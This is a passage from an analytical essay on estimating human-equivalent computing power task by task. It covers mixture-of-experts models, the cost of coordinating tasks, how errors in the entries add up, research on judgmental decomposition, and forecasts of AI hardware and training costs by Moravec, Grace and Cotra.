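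None of these experiments measured the FLOP/s that the brain saves. The recordings could show similar patterns of activity for two tasks but miss additional work that the brain does for each.

### Why shared parts make it harder to do two things at once

Driscoll and colleagues' networks did one task on each trial. Other researchers have trained networks that can be instructed to do several tasks at once, as *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) describes. Each task has its own input, which steers the network's middle layer towards the representation that the task requires and blocks irrelevant outputs. When two tasks are requested together, both inputs are switched on and the network receives the sum of their signals.

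Whether a network can do two tasks at once depends on whether it has learned shared or separate representations for them. The tasks can run together if each has its own units, but they interfere if both need the same units to represent different things. *Navigating the Trade-Off* therefore distinguishes learning many tasks, which benefits from sharing, from doing many at once, which requires separation. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) studies the same problem in networks where one to five tasks depend on the same part of the input.

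The total for a person depends on how many tasks they do at once. Sharing one mechanism among many tasks saves computing power if the person does them in turn. To do two of them at once on different inputs, a machine must either have a second copy of the mechanism or run the first one twice as fast, and either way the computing power for the two tasks adds up again. People often switch between tasks instead. Someone who tries to write an email during a phone call, for example, usually stops listening while they type.

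### Stored knowledge adds up even when FLOP/s don't

A person who learns Portuguese after learning chess has more to remember, but doesn't need more FLOP/s if they never use both at once. Likewise, a machine that does tasks in turn needs only enough FLOP/s for the most demanding one, but enough storage for the knowledge that all of them require.

Mixture-of-experts models such as Mistral Large 4 activate only a few of their small networks, or experts, for each token. This lets Mistral Large 4 talk at human speed with about a twentieth of the FLOP/s it would need if it used all its parameters for every token. It still needs about a terabyte of memory to store all its parameters at one byte each.

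This is good evidence that a system can store far more knowledge than it uses at any moment. It is weaker evidence about human tasks, because the experts don't correspond to abilities such as law or cookery. The model learns its own division of work and may use different experts for neighbouring words in the same sentence. A model that activated all trillion parameters might also perform better, in which case using only some of them saves computation but lowers quality.

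A collection of current systems that covered a person's range of tasks would need most of its FLOP/s for handling objects but most of its storage for language. Mistral Large 4 has about 1e12 parameters, while the largest version of π0.7, a model for handling objects, has about 1.9e10, including the model that generates pictures of its goals. The language model accounts for about 98% of their combined parameters.

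### The cost of coordinating separate abilities

Simply adding up the computation needed for each task overestimates the total when tasks share work, because the shared work is counted more than once. The sum also leaves out coordination, which is the extra computation needed to choose among separate abilities, connect them and combine their results. The size of that omission depends heavily on what has to be coordinated.

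Choosing can be very cheap. In a typical mixture-of-experts model, each layer scores all the experts by multiplying the token's list of numbers by one set of weights per expert. Suppose Mistral Large 4 had GPT-3's dimensions, with 96 layers and lists of 12,288 numbers. Scoring 128 experts would then take:

2 × 12,288 × 128 × 96 ≈ 3e8 FLOP per token

That is about 0.3% of the 1e11 FLOP the model uses per token. In Driscoll and colleagues' 256-unit networks, about 5% of the connections specify the task.

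The researchers told those networks which task to do, though. People often have to work that out for themselves, and so did the monkeys in Tafazoli and colleagues' study, which had already learned all three tasks but weren't told when the task changed. Fifteen trials after a switch to the shape task, they were right only 47% of the time, and they didn't reach 71% until trial 75. Measuring the computation a machine needs to judge shapes would leave out the work of discovering that shape is what matters.

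Combining information can also take more computation than processing each part separately, because a language model uses more computation per token on attention as its text gets longer. Suppose a model with GPT-3's dimensions could read a text long enough to contain two reports of 37,000 tokens each. Reading the reports separately would take about 3.2e16 FLOP. Reading them as one text, so that it could compare them, would take about 3.9e16 FLOP, or 20% more. Adding two separate estimates for "read a report" would leave out that extra computation.

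For physical tasks, the extra computation can be much greater than the computation for the parts. Generating π0.7's goal pictures, which help connect an instruction to the movements that carry it out, takes dozens of times as much computation as generating the movements. An estimate for the separate steps of cooking a sweet potato would also leave out the coach π0.7 needed to complete them. Some of this may be due to weaknesses in current robots, and a better-trained model might need less help.

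Moravec thought that a machine able to do many jobs might need ten times the resources of a machine built for just one, though he gave no derivation. Applying his factor to the example with A, B and C would raise the total from 1.2e12 to 1.2e13 FLOP/s. This increase is far larger than the saving from sharing the visual stage.

But Moravec was comparing special-purpose computers with general-purpose ones. A chip designed for one job can leave out the circuits that make a general computer programmable, as Deep Blue's chess chips did. Those circuits take up space and use energy, but they don't necessarily perform more floating-point operations. So his factor is a reasonable guess for hardware, but it isn't an estimate of how many more FLOP/s a general AI model needs than a narrow one.

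Translation gives a more direct comparison. The Google system that Drexler used as an example needed about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence a second. If a sentence has 20 words, Mistral Large 4 has to read about 26 tokens and write about 26 more:

52 × 1.04e11 ≈ 5e12 FLOP/s

For translation, the general model uses about 50 times as much computing power as the specialised system from 2016. But it probably also translates better, and a new specialised system might need less than the old one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to generality.

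Mistral Large 4 also does many other language tasks, and adding another doesn't increase the computation it needs per token. Fifty specialised systems at 1e11 FLOP/s each would need as much computation as the general model if they all ran at once, and a fiftieth as much if only one ran at a time. The total for a set of narrow systems can therefore be higher or lower than the computation needed by a general system that replaces them, depending on how many there are. The largest figure for any one narrow system is likely to be too low an estimate, because a general system may need to be large even for an easy task.

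### Is there a task that takes the whole brain?

Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that, given a broad enough range of tasks, the brain does at least some of them about as efficiently as possible and with most of its resources. He also required that a machine be about as useful as the brain across all the inputs that a brain might receive. The suggestion is untested, but if true, it would have large consequences for estimates based on a list of tasks.

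Let B be the FLOP/s needed to run the brain's own methods on a computer. Since one brain does everything a person does, B is enough for each task, and for any set of tasks that the person does at once. So the least computing power that the hardest task requires can't be more than B. If Christiano is right, it can't be much less than B either:

least cost of the hardest task ≈ B

If a person reuses the same computing power for different tasks, adding up the tasks' requirements would be a serious mistake. Suppose the person's total computing power, B, is 1e15 FLOP/s and 20 tasks each need nearly all of it. The requirements add up to about 2e16 FLOP/s, but the person does the tasks one at a time with 1e15. In principle, we could estimate only the hardest task and ignore the rest.

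It would also mean that some tasks need a lot of compute however much algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms reduce the price of reaching a given test score about threefold a year. For a task that the brain already does almost as efficiently as possible, that decline would have to stop when the compute needed got close to B. And if the most demanding task on a list took 1e13 FLOP/s when B was 1e15, either the list would be missing the hardest task or the program would not really match a person at the listed one.

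These limits apply only to the minimum computing power that tasks require. A wasteful program can use more than B for an easy task, so measuring more than B for a program doesn't show that a person needs more than B.

It is uncertain whether any task uses most of the brain. Carlsmith expects that one could construct such tasks, even though many tasks need only part of it. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had kept large, energy-hungry parts of the brain that were strictly unnecessary. But some people keep many abilities after losing a great deal of brain tissue. He cites a study by Pulsifer and colleagues (2004) of 71 patients who had a hemispherectomy, which removes or disconnects one half of the brain, to treat severe seizures. Of the 53 patients with IQ results, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points. However, the earlier scores were from before surgery, when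 the diseased half may already have been working badly. Carlsmith also thinks leaving out unneeded parts of the brain is unlikely to change an estimate by as much as a factor of ten.

Even a task that involves most of the brain doesn't necessarily use it efficiently. When monkeys sorted objects into red and green, Tafazoli and colleagues found information about colour in all five brain regions they recorded, yet a computer can do this sorting with very little arithmetic. Christiano's suggestion requires tasks for which no program could do much better than the brain, and nobody can show that a task meets this requirement without knowing the best possible program for it.

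His conditions also make the "task" very broad. Carrying out any reasonable request from a colleague counts as one task, but it draws on language, memory, planning and much of what the person knows. If only tasks that broad need the whole brain, every estimate on a list of narrow tasks could be correct and the largest could still be well below B.

A list of the tasks people do today may leave out the hardest task the brain could learn. In an appendix, Carlsmith considers defining the brain's capacity by the most demanding useful task it could learn to do, given unlimited training time and the best possible trainers. He acknowledges that such a task would probably be much harder than what people usually mean by human-level performance.

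### An illustrative total

The compute used by current and recent systems is enough to estimate a rough total. In this table, the lower and higher figures come from different systems or different ways of running them. "Unknown" marks tasks that no system has done to a human standard under conditions where anyone could count the FLOP.

| Task | Lower figure (FLOP/s) | Higher figure (FLOP/s) | Source of the two figures |
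|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | 1e9 | 1e9 | Deep Speech 2 |
| Label ten pictures a second | 1e10 | 2.6e13 | EfficientNet-B2; CoAtNet-7 |
| Hold a conversation | 3e11 | 3e12 | Mistral Large 4, without and with reasoning before each reply |
| Solve an hour-long mathematics problem | 1.4e12 | 2.5e13 | Mistral Large 4, one attempt; eight attempts, including attention |
| Walk and balance | 2e7 | 2e10 | Small humanoid controller; Helix 02 |
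| Handle objects with two arms | 8e12 | 9e14 | π0 at two passes a second; π0.7 with goal pictures |
| Loosen a corroded nut by touch | unknown | unknown | – |
| Do an office job to an employer's standard | unknown | unknown | – |
| Learn a trade over several years | unknown | unknown | – |
| Cook by smell and taste | unknown | unknown | – |
| **Sum of the known costs** | **9.7e12** | **9.5e14** | |
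| **Walking, handling objects and talking at once** | **8.3e12** | **9.0e14** | |
| **Largest known cost** | **8e12** | **9e14** | |

For this list, adding up the computing power each task needs gives a similar result to taking the largest figure. The sum is about 20% above the maximum in the lower column and 6% above it in the higher one, because handling objects takes far more computing power than any other task. Correcting for work that tasks share also changes little. If a robot's own vision could replace the separate program that labels pictures, the higher sum would fall by less than 3%.

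The agreement depends on the list being short. "Handle objects" is one entry, but it could just as well be split into 100, such as folding shirts, loading a dishwasher and making espresso. At 8e12 FLOP/s each, they would raise the lower sum to about 8e14, while the maximum would stay at 8e12. Since π0 is one model that does such tasks in turn, the maximum is the better guide here.

The higher figure happens to be close to Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 for the brain, but this is not independent support for his estimate. Nearly all of the higher figure comes from generating pictures for a robot every four seconds. If the robot needed new pictures only every 40 seconds, the figure would be about 1e14.

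Most of the systems in the table also perform worse than people at the full version of the task. The known figures measure the computing power these systems use, and no one has shown that this much would be enough to match a person.

The effect of the unknown entries on the totals depends on their size. If loosening the nut took 1e12 FLOP/s, the lower sum would rise by about 10% and the maximum wouldn't change. If it took 1e16, both totals would be about 1e16 or more, and the known entries would hardly affect them.

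## How wrong is the total likely to be?

Counting shared work twice always makes the total too high, and leaving tasks out always makes it too low. The effect of errors in the individual figures is harder to predict. They may largely cancel, or one of them may largely determine the total.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose a list has 100 tasks, each estimated at 1e12 FLOP/s, and each estimate is typically 50% too high or too low. If the errors are independent, many of the overestimates will offset underestimates, and the total of 1e14 will typically be wrong by only 5%. For n tasks with equal costs, the formula is:

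error of the total = r × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n)

Here r is the typical error of one entry (its standard deviation, as a fraction of the computing power the task needs), and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two entries. The errors are independent when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1 every entry is wrong by the same proportion, and the total is no more accurate than a single entry. Even a modest correlation makes the total much less accurate. With ρ at 0.25, the typical error of the total is about 25%, and it would still be 25% if the list had a million tasks.

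Estimates for human tasks share at least two sources of error. One is the standard for "human level". If the list counts a program as matching people once it reaches their benchmark score, and such programs generally do worse than people at real work, nearly every entry will be too low. The other is the generation of AI systems used to produce the figures. If later systems can do the same tasks with a quarter of the arithmetic, every entry was at least four times the minimum. These errors push the total in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

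A single wrong fact can also affect several entries. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, taught people to check a numerical answer by working it out in steps of their own, but wrong facts in the steps could seriously bias the results. In the illustrative total, the figures for conversation and mathematics both depend on Mistral Large 4 having about 52 billion active parameters. If it had twice as many, both figures would roughly double.

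### The largest entry decides the total

Errors also cancel only if no entry is much larger than the rest. Suppose 99 tasks take 1e10 FLOP/s each and one takes 1e14:

99 × 1e10 + 1e14 ≈ 1.01e14

Leaving out the largest task removes 99% of the total. If the estimates for the other 99 tasks are all ten times too low, correcting them raises the total by only 9%.

One can work out how many equal entries would average out errors as well as a given list does:

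effective number of entries = (Σ cᵢ)² ÷ Σ cᵢ²

This gives 100 for 100 equal entries, but only 1.02 for the list above. The six known entries in the illustrative total are equivalent to 1.4 equal entries in the lower column and 1.1 in the higher one. Nearly all the uncertainty in the known part of the total therefore comes from the entry for handling objects, which ranges from 8e12 to 9e14 FLOP/s. Better measurements of speech recognition or walking would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

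### Why typical values add up to too little

When an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, it can be too low by a much larger amount than it can be too high. A task estimated at 1e11 FLOP/s might take 1e10 or 1e12. The estimate is too high by 9e10 in the first case and too low by 9e11 in the second, so the average of the two possibilities is about 5e11, five times the estimate.

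The usual way to describe such errors is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. The median is the value that the true cost is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean is higher:

mean = median × e^(s² ÷ 2)

Here s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, s is ln 10, or about 2.3, and the mean is about 14 times the median. For 100 tasks with a median of 1e11 FLOP/s each, the medians add up to 1e13, but the expected total is:

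100 × 14 × 1e11 = 1.4e14

This isn't only a quirk of averages. If the errors are independent, a few of the 100 tasks will almost certainly take far more than their medians. The largest would typically take about 3e13 by itself, three times the sum of all the medians. If every task is wrong by the same factor, by contrast, the total is as likely to be below 1e13 as above it:

| Errors in the 100 tasks | Median total (FLOP/s) | Expected total (FLOP/s) | Range with about a two-thirds chance |
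|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 1e14 | 1.4e14 | roughly 7e13 to 2e14 |
| The same factor for every task | 1e13 | 1.4e14 | 1e12 to 1e14 |

The expected total is the same in both cases, but it is sensitive to the assumed size of the errors. The mean is 1.8 times the median if the standard deviation is a factor of three, about 300 times if it is a factor of 30, and about 40,000 times if it is a factor of 100. With errors that large, most of the mean comes from very unlikely, enormous values, so the median of the total and a range around it are more informative. To find both, one can draw a random amount of computing power for each task, add the amounts and repeat this thousands of times.

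The same reasoning applies to the four unknown entries in the illustrative total, such as loosening a corroded nut by touch. Suppose each has a median of 1e13 FLOP/s and an independent error with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Each then has an 84% chance of needing less than 1e14 FLOP/s, and the chance that all four do is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. So there is about a 50% chance that at least one needs more than 1e14, which is about ten times the lower sum of all the known entries.

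This assumes that the listed figures are medians and the true requirements scatter around them. Measurements can also scatter around the true values, and then the correction goes the other way. If 100 tasks really take 1e11 each, and the estimates are wrong by the same random factors as before, the estimates will add up to about 1.4e14 on average, although the true total is 1e13. The largest estimate will typically be about 3e13, or 300 times too high. Taking the maximum instead of the sum doesn't avoid this problem, because the largest entry is often a large overestimate. The largest entries are worth measuring again with a different system, since they affect the result most and are the most likely to be too high.

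### Does it help to estimate in parts?

Psychologists have tested whether people estimate a quantity better by breaking it into parts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One answered questions directly, and the other answered versions of them broken into steps. The steps improved people's answers, especially on problems they knew little about.

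In 1988 MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic did a similar study with 16 problems. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed the results using an error ratio: the estimate divided by the right answer, or the reverse, whichever is above 1. Six of the quantities, including cigarettes and imported cars, had answers of more than seven digits, and people's guesses varied widely. For these, the group's combined direct estimate was typically wrong by a factor of 99, while the estimate built from parts was wrong by a factor of 3. Five others, such as the number of marriages, were smaller, and the guesses were closer together. For those, the direct estimates were better, typically wrong by a factor of 1.8, compared with 2.3 for the estimates built from parts.

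MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment with 280 people, whom they recruited through a University of Oregon newspaper and assigned at random to estimate either the whole quantity or its parts. These are the average error ratios (geometric means):

| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | Right answer | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
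| Presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 17 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
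| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Estimating in parts was more accurate for five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and trousers could easily be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as about 20-fold, but that figure comes from subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

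For three of the four small quantities, estimating in parts did worse than estimating the whole directly. The problem about Argentine immigrants shows why. One step required the US population, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two. They also disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, and their errors in the parts weren't independent.

Judging from these results, splitting an estimate into parts should help under three conditions: the quantity is very large and people are very unsure of it, the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and errors in the parts don't strongly tend in the same direction. An estimate of a person's computing power clearly meets the first. It meets the second for tasks that machines already do, since anyone can count the FLOP they use, but not for tasks that no machine does. It probably fails the third, because the entries use the same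 standard of human level and the same generation of AI systems.

The experiments should also be applied here with caution, for two reasons. First, they split quantities into factors to multiply, whereas the task-by-task method adds. Shared errors compound in a product, so two factors that are each 20% too high make the answer 44% too high, while a sum whose items are all 20% too high is only 20% too high. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the individual entries, which are often products, such as FLOP per token times tokens per second. Second, the experiments compared splitting a quantity with making an unaided guess. The main alternatives to a list of tasks are estimates from the brain, which are also built from parts, such as the number of synapses and how often they carry signals, so evidence that a list beats a guess wouldn't show that it beats those estimates.

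Some evidence suggests that splitting helps by cancelling random errors. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Probabilities calculated from several separate judgements were more accurate than those the students gave directly, and more consistent when the students answered again. The paper attributes this partly to a reduction in random error, which does not help with errors that the parts share.

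Splitting can also go too far. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* warns that breaking up a problem may produce worse answers than direct judgement if it makes the problem less conceptually simple. For example, a single program can hold a conversation, so we can measure the computing power that task needs. If we divided the task into choosing words, judging the listener's mood and deciding when to speak, we would have to guess a figure for each.

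Estimating in parts also does little to reduce overconfidence. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. Those who estimated in parts expected 33%, but only 9% were. A range around a total should probably be wider than feels natural.

### When the parts add up to more than the whole

People also tend to judge an event more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen. In one experiment, people estimated that natural causes account for 58% of US deaths. Others estimated three parts of that category separately, giving 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A more detailed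 description reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes those possibilities more vivid.

Experts do this too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of the doctors judged the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half saw three more named diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

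In another of their studies, 52 doctors each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart patient, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, asked 115 people how likely a student was to be taking each of four subjects, when the student had to be taking one of them. Only seven people gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less.

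In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some cases in which the parts added up to more than the whole and others in which they added up to less.

Unlike probabilities, FLOP/s don't have to add up to a fixed total, and a measured FLOP count doesn't depend on how somebody describes the task. So this bias matters mainly where the method relies on judgement. If someone fills a gap in the list with a single guess for "everything else", the guess is likely to be too low, like the doctors' 50% for "none of the above". Brain shares are also judgements. Someone who considers speech, sight and movement one at a time may give each too large a share, which makes the estimate for the whole brain too low.

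Still, this bias is small compared with other uncertainty in these estimates. Naming the diagnoses raised the doctors' answer by a factor of about 1.4, while the lower and higher figures for handling objects differ by a factor of more than 100. Tversky and Koehler also found that the bias was weaker when people judged how often something happens rather than how probable it is.

### A test on a phone

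Nobody can check a total for a person, because nobody knows the right answer, but researchers could test the method on a machine whose capacity is known. For example, they could list every program on a phone, estimate the FLOP/s each one needs, combine the figures and compare the result with what the phone's processor can do. Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience in a similar way by applying them to the 6502 chip.

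To make the test fair, the person making the estimate should know only what each program does and how fast, without seeing the phone's code, just as we can't see the brain's. They would then find different software that does the same job on another computer and count its FLOP. The comparison must include all the phone's chips that do arithmetic, since the graphics chip may do far more than the main processor. The test works better for games and image processing than for tasks such as sorting messages, which need hardly any floating-point operations.

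Suppose the phone can perform 2e12 FLOP/s and has 100 programs. One game needs 1.5e12, nine photo and video programs need 1e11 each, and the other 90 need 1e9 each:

| Programs on the list | Sum (FLOP/s) | Sum ÷ capacity | Largest (FLOP/s) | Largest ÷ capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 2.5e12 | 1.2 | 1.5e12 | 0.75 |
| All 100, plus 50 more photo programs | 7.5e12 | 3.7 | 1.5e12 | 0.75 |
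| All except the game | 9.9e11 | 0.5 | 1e11 | 0.05 |

With the original 100 programs, both the sum and the largest figure are close to the phone's capacity. But the sum is close partly by luck, since it triples when the owner installs 50 more photo programs on the same phone. The largest figure is close because the list includes the game. An estimate for a person is more like the last row, because the tasks that machines can't yet do may be the most demanding ones. A tester could imitate this by leaving out the most demanding programs and seeing how far the estimate falls.

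If the method passed, it would show that it's possible to work out a machine's capacity from what the machine does, at least when its programs use most of that capacity. Phones may be an easy case because game developers often write for the fastest ones available. A brain's abilities might not use most of its capacity, so passing would be encouraging but wouldn't validate the figure for a person.

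A total far above the phone's capacity would mean that the method adds up programs that never run together, or that the substitute software is wasteful. A total far below it could mean that the list lacks the most demanding program, but the phone may also just be faster than its owner needs. If nothing on the phone ever uses more than 1e11 FLOP/s, then 1e11 is the correct estimate of how much is enough, even though the phone can do 2e12.

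A second test would settle that question. The tester could run the phone's programs, in the combinations people use, on a slower processor with the estimated speed and ample memory. If the programs kept up, the estimated speed would be enough, whatever the phone's full capacity.

Testing the method on one phone wouldn't be enough to judge its typical error, so it would be better to repeat the comparison on, say, 20 machines of different kinds, such as games consoles, cars and cameras. If the estimates were nearly always within a factor of three of the computing power each machine needed, the method itself would add little to the uncertainty in the estimate for each task. If they were often wrong by a factor of 100 on machines that engineers designed and fully understand, there would be little reason to expect an estimate for a person to be more accurate.

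## What can a forecaster do with such an estimate?

To work out when human-equivalent hardware becomes affordable, a forecaster needs three numbers besides the estimate in FLOP/s:

years to wait = ln(P ÷ A) ÷ ln g

P is the hardware's price now, A is the price at which someone would buy it, and g is the factor by which the price falls each year. If a human-equivalent computer costs $64,000, buyers would pay $1,000 and the price halves every year, the wait is six years.

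A large error in the FLOP/s estimate changes the date by less than one might expect. If prices fall tenfold every four years, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the date four years too early. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s therefore gives dates spanning 16 years, and the choice of A can change the date just as much.

### Forecasts from 1998 to 2015

Moravec set A at $1,000. In 1998, supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars already came within a factor of 100 of his figure for the brain, 1e14 instructions per second. But he thought nobody would use such a machine for work any person can do when physicists needed it for simulations. Computer performance seemed to him to be doubling every year, and he predicted that home computers would reach that speed before 2030.

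J. Storrs Hall, in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, rated machines by the power of ten of their operations per second. A top-end PC of the time scored 11, and a person doing sums with pencil and paper scored about −2. The Foresight Institute reproduces his three levels of "human-equivalent processing power":

| Level | Rating | Operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | 11 | 1e11 | The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's view that existing computers were fast enough |
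| Moravec | 13.5 | 3e13 | The average of Moravec's ratings of 13 and 14 |
| Kurzweil | 16 | 1e16 | 1e11 neurons × 1e4 connections × 100 firings per second, cut tenfold because the brain rarely works flat out |

Hall assumed that computers would gain 2.5 points per decade at a given price, so a PC would need 20 years to climb from 11 to 16. On that assumption, cheap Kurzweil-level machines would arrive in the late 2020s. His own best guess was the Moravec level, which he expected to cost $1,000 by about 2020. Two years after the book, he wrote that graphics cards were ahead of this forecast, since a card with a couple of trillion FLOP/s cost about $500. Sixteen such cards, for $8,000, would have reached the Moravec level.

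Katja Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, calculated an hourly cost instead. She converted Moravec's 1e14 instructions per second to about 3e13 FLOP/s, using a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom had found in real computers. Hardware cost about 1e-13 dollars for each FLOP/s that it supplied for an hour, so the brain came to:

3e13 × 1e-13 = $3 per hour

By this calculation, hardware became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Moravec's own graph put that point at about 2020, mainly because he used a price of $1,000. Grace thought someone would build the machine once it cost $1 million, since a computer that replaced a $50-an-hour worker for three years could be worth that much. The thousandfold difference in A moved the date by a little over a decade.

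She repeated the calculation for other brain estimates. The last column below shows the results for the H100 chip, assuming 1e15 FLOP/s and the 2023 price of about $40,000 that *GATE* uses. These figures spread the price over three years of continuous use and exclude electricity.

| Estimate for the brain | FLOP/s | Cost per hour, 2015 | Cost per hour on an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted | 3e13 | $3 | $0.05 |
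| Carlsmith's central figure | 1e15 | $100 | $1.50 |
| Kurzweil | 1e16 | $1,000 | $15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simple neurons | 1e18 | $100,000 | $1,500 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 1e22 | $1 billion | $15 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | 1e25 | $1 trillion | $15 billion |

Grace expected costs to fall tenfold every four years, or 100-fold by 2023. On these figures, they fell about 70-fold. However, the H100's speed is for the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, so costs fell less for ordinary calculations.

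### What happened when the hardware arrived?

At the H100's price, $1,000 bought 2.5e13 FLOP/s in 2023. If that grew by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for AI chips, it would be about 8e13 in 2026. Moravec's forecast for the hardware was therefore close. AI systems had very different abilities at the various levels:

| Hardware | Year | What AI systems could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1e11 operations per second in a top-end PC | 2007 | Beat the best chess players, but not hold an ordinary conversation |
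| 3e13 FLOP/s for about $8,000 | 2009 | Much the same |
| 3e13 FLOP/s for $3 an hour | 2015 | Label photographs and transcribe speech about as well as people on standard tests |
| 1e15 FLOP/s for $40,000 | 2023 | Hold a conversation, write short programs and answer exam questions |
| About 8e13 FLOP/s for $1,000 | 2026 | Solve very hard mathematics problems, but not do a researcher's job to an employer's standard |

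Hardware at the Minsky and Moravec levels became affordable without leading to anything like a human-level machine. Grace had pointed out that if we were sure we had passed human-level hardware uneventfully, we could rule out that hardware was overwhelmingly important. But matching the brain may take more than 3e13 FLOP/s, in which case human-level hardware became affordable later than those estimates implied.

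There is still a good case that hardware estimates predicted the timing well. Moravec named the 2020s at a time when many AI researchers expected to need centuries, and machines became capable across a wide range of mental work in that decade. He also attributed the field's earlier disappointments to slow hardware. The power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because researchers bought ever cheaper machines instead of faster ones. It then rose to 500 million by 1998, and programs that read text and recognised speech began to work.

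The economist Robin Hanson doubted that explanation. He argued that if the typical researcher's computer determined the pace of progress, one could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. He also noted that vision, speech and chess were the areas that researchers had long considered limited by computing power. Many researchers worked on problems they thought were limited by knowledge, where a faster computer might not help. Language models have since acquired much of that knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text, which takes enormous computing power. Their success supports Moravec's emphasis on hardware, but the computers that mattered were those used to train the models.

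The predicted dates have been less stable than the 1998 paper suggests. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Estimates of the brain's computing power range from 1e11 to 1e25 FLOP/s, so somebody was likely to name the right decade, and one good forecast is therefore weak evidence for the method.

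### Why running cost doesn't give a date

Mistral Large 4 needs about 3e11 FLOP/s to talk at human speed, only three times what Hall's 2007 PC could do. Ignoring memory, a few such PCs could have held a conversation with the right software. But creating that software by training a model takes far more computation. GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOP to train, which would have taken one of those PCs about 95,000 years.

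Moravec expected training to need bigger machines. He imagined factories where supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer would train programs and copy them into the robots. At 1e17 operations per second, such a machine could train GPT-3 in about five weeks. But it would need 16 years for the largest training run at the start of 2025, which *GATE* puts at 5e25 FLOP.

Computing power also can't replace all the trial and error of research. In reply to Hanson, Moravec imagined 1,000 researchers whose computers became fast enough for human-level AI in year 20. If ten of them took over the whole budget, they would have such computers in year 14. He doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then.

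This gives another explanation for why Moravec's forecast of the 2020s succeeded. When $1,000 buys 1e14 FLOP/s, $1 billion buys 1e20 FLOP/s, enough to perform about 8e26 FLOP in three months. The same fall in prices makes a brain-sized computer cheap to own and a very large training run possible. The year when running a system becomes affordable may therefore be a useful guide to when training one does, but only if the ratio between the two costs stays roughly what it was when someone chose the threshold.

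### From running cost to training cost

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* explains how Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the brain's computation in 2020 to estimate training requirements directly. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network that uses as much computation to run as the brain does. She then lowered that estimate each year to account for better algorithms, and worked out when a developer could afford the training.

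A simplified version of the conversion is:

training FLOP ≈ 3 × c × h × D

Here c is the computing power needed to run the network, in FLOP/s, h is the number of seconds of work in each training example, and D is the number of examples. The factor of 3 is there because adjusting a network's parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as running it once. Suppose c is 1e15 and training takes a trillion examples. If each example covers one second of work, training takes 3e27 FLOP. If each covers a month, because the system can learn long projects only by completing them, training takes about 8e33 FLOP. That is 2.6 million times as much computation for the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

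Cotra combined several such estimates in a weighted average. For the lowest, she assumed that a machine could learn as efficiently as a person. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a person performs about 1e24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life. For another, she counted the computation in all animals' brains throughout evolution. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, was around 2050.

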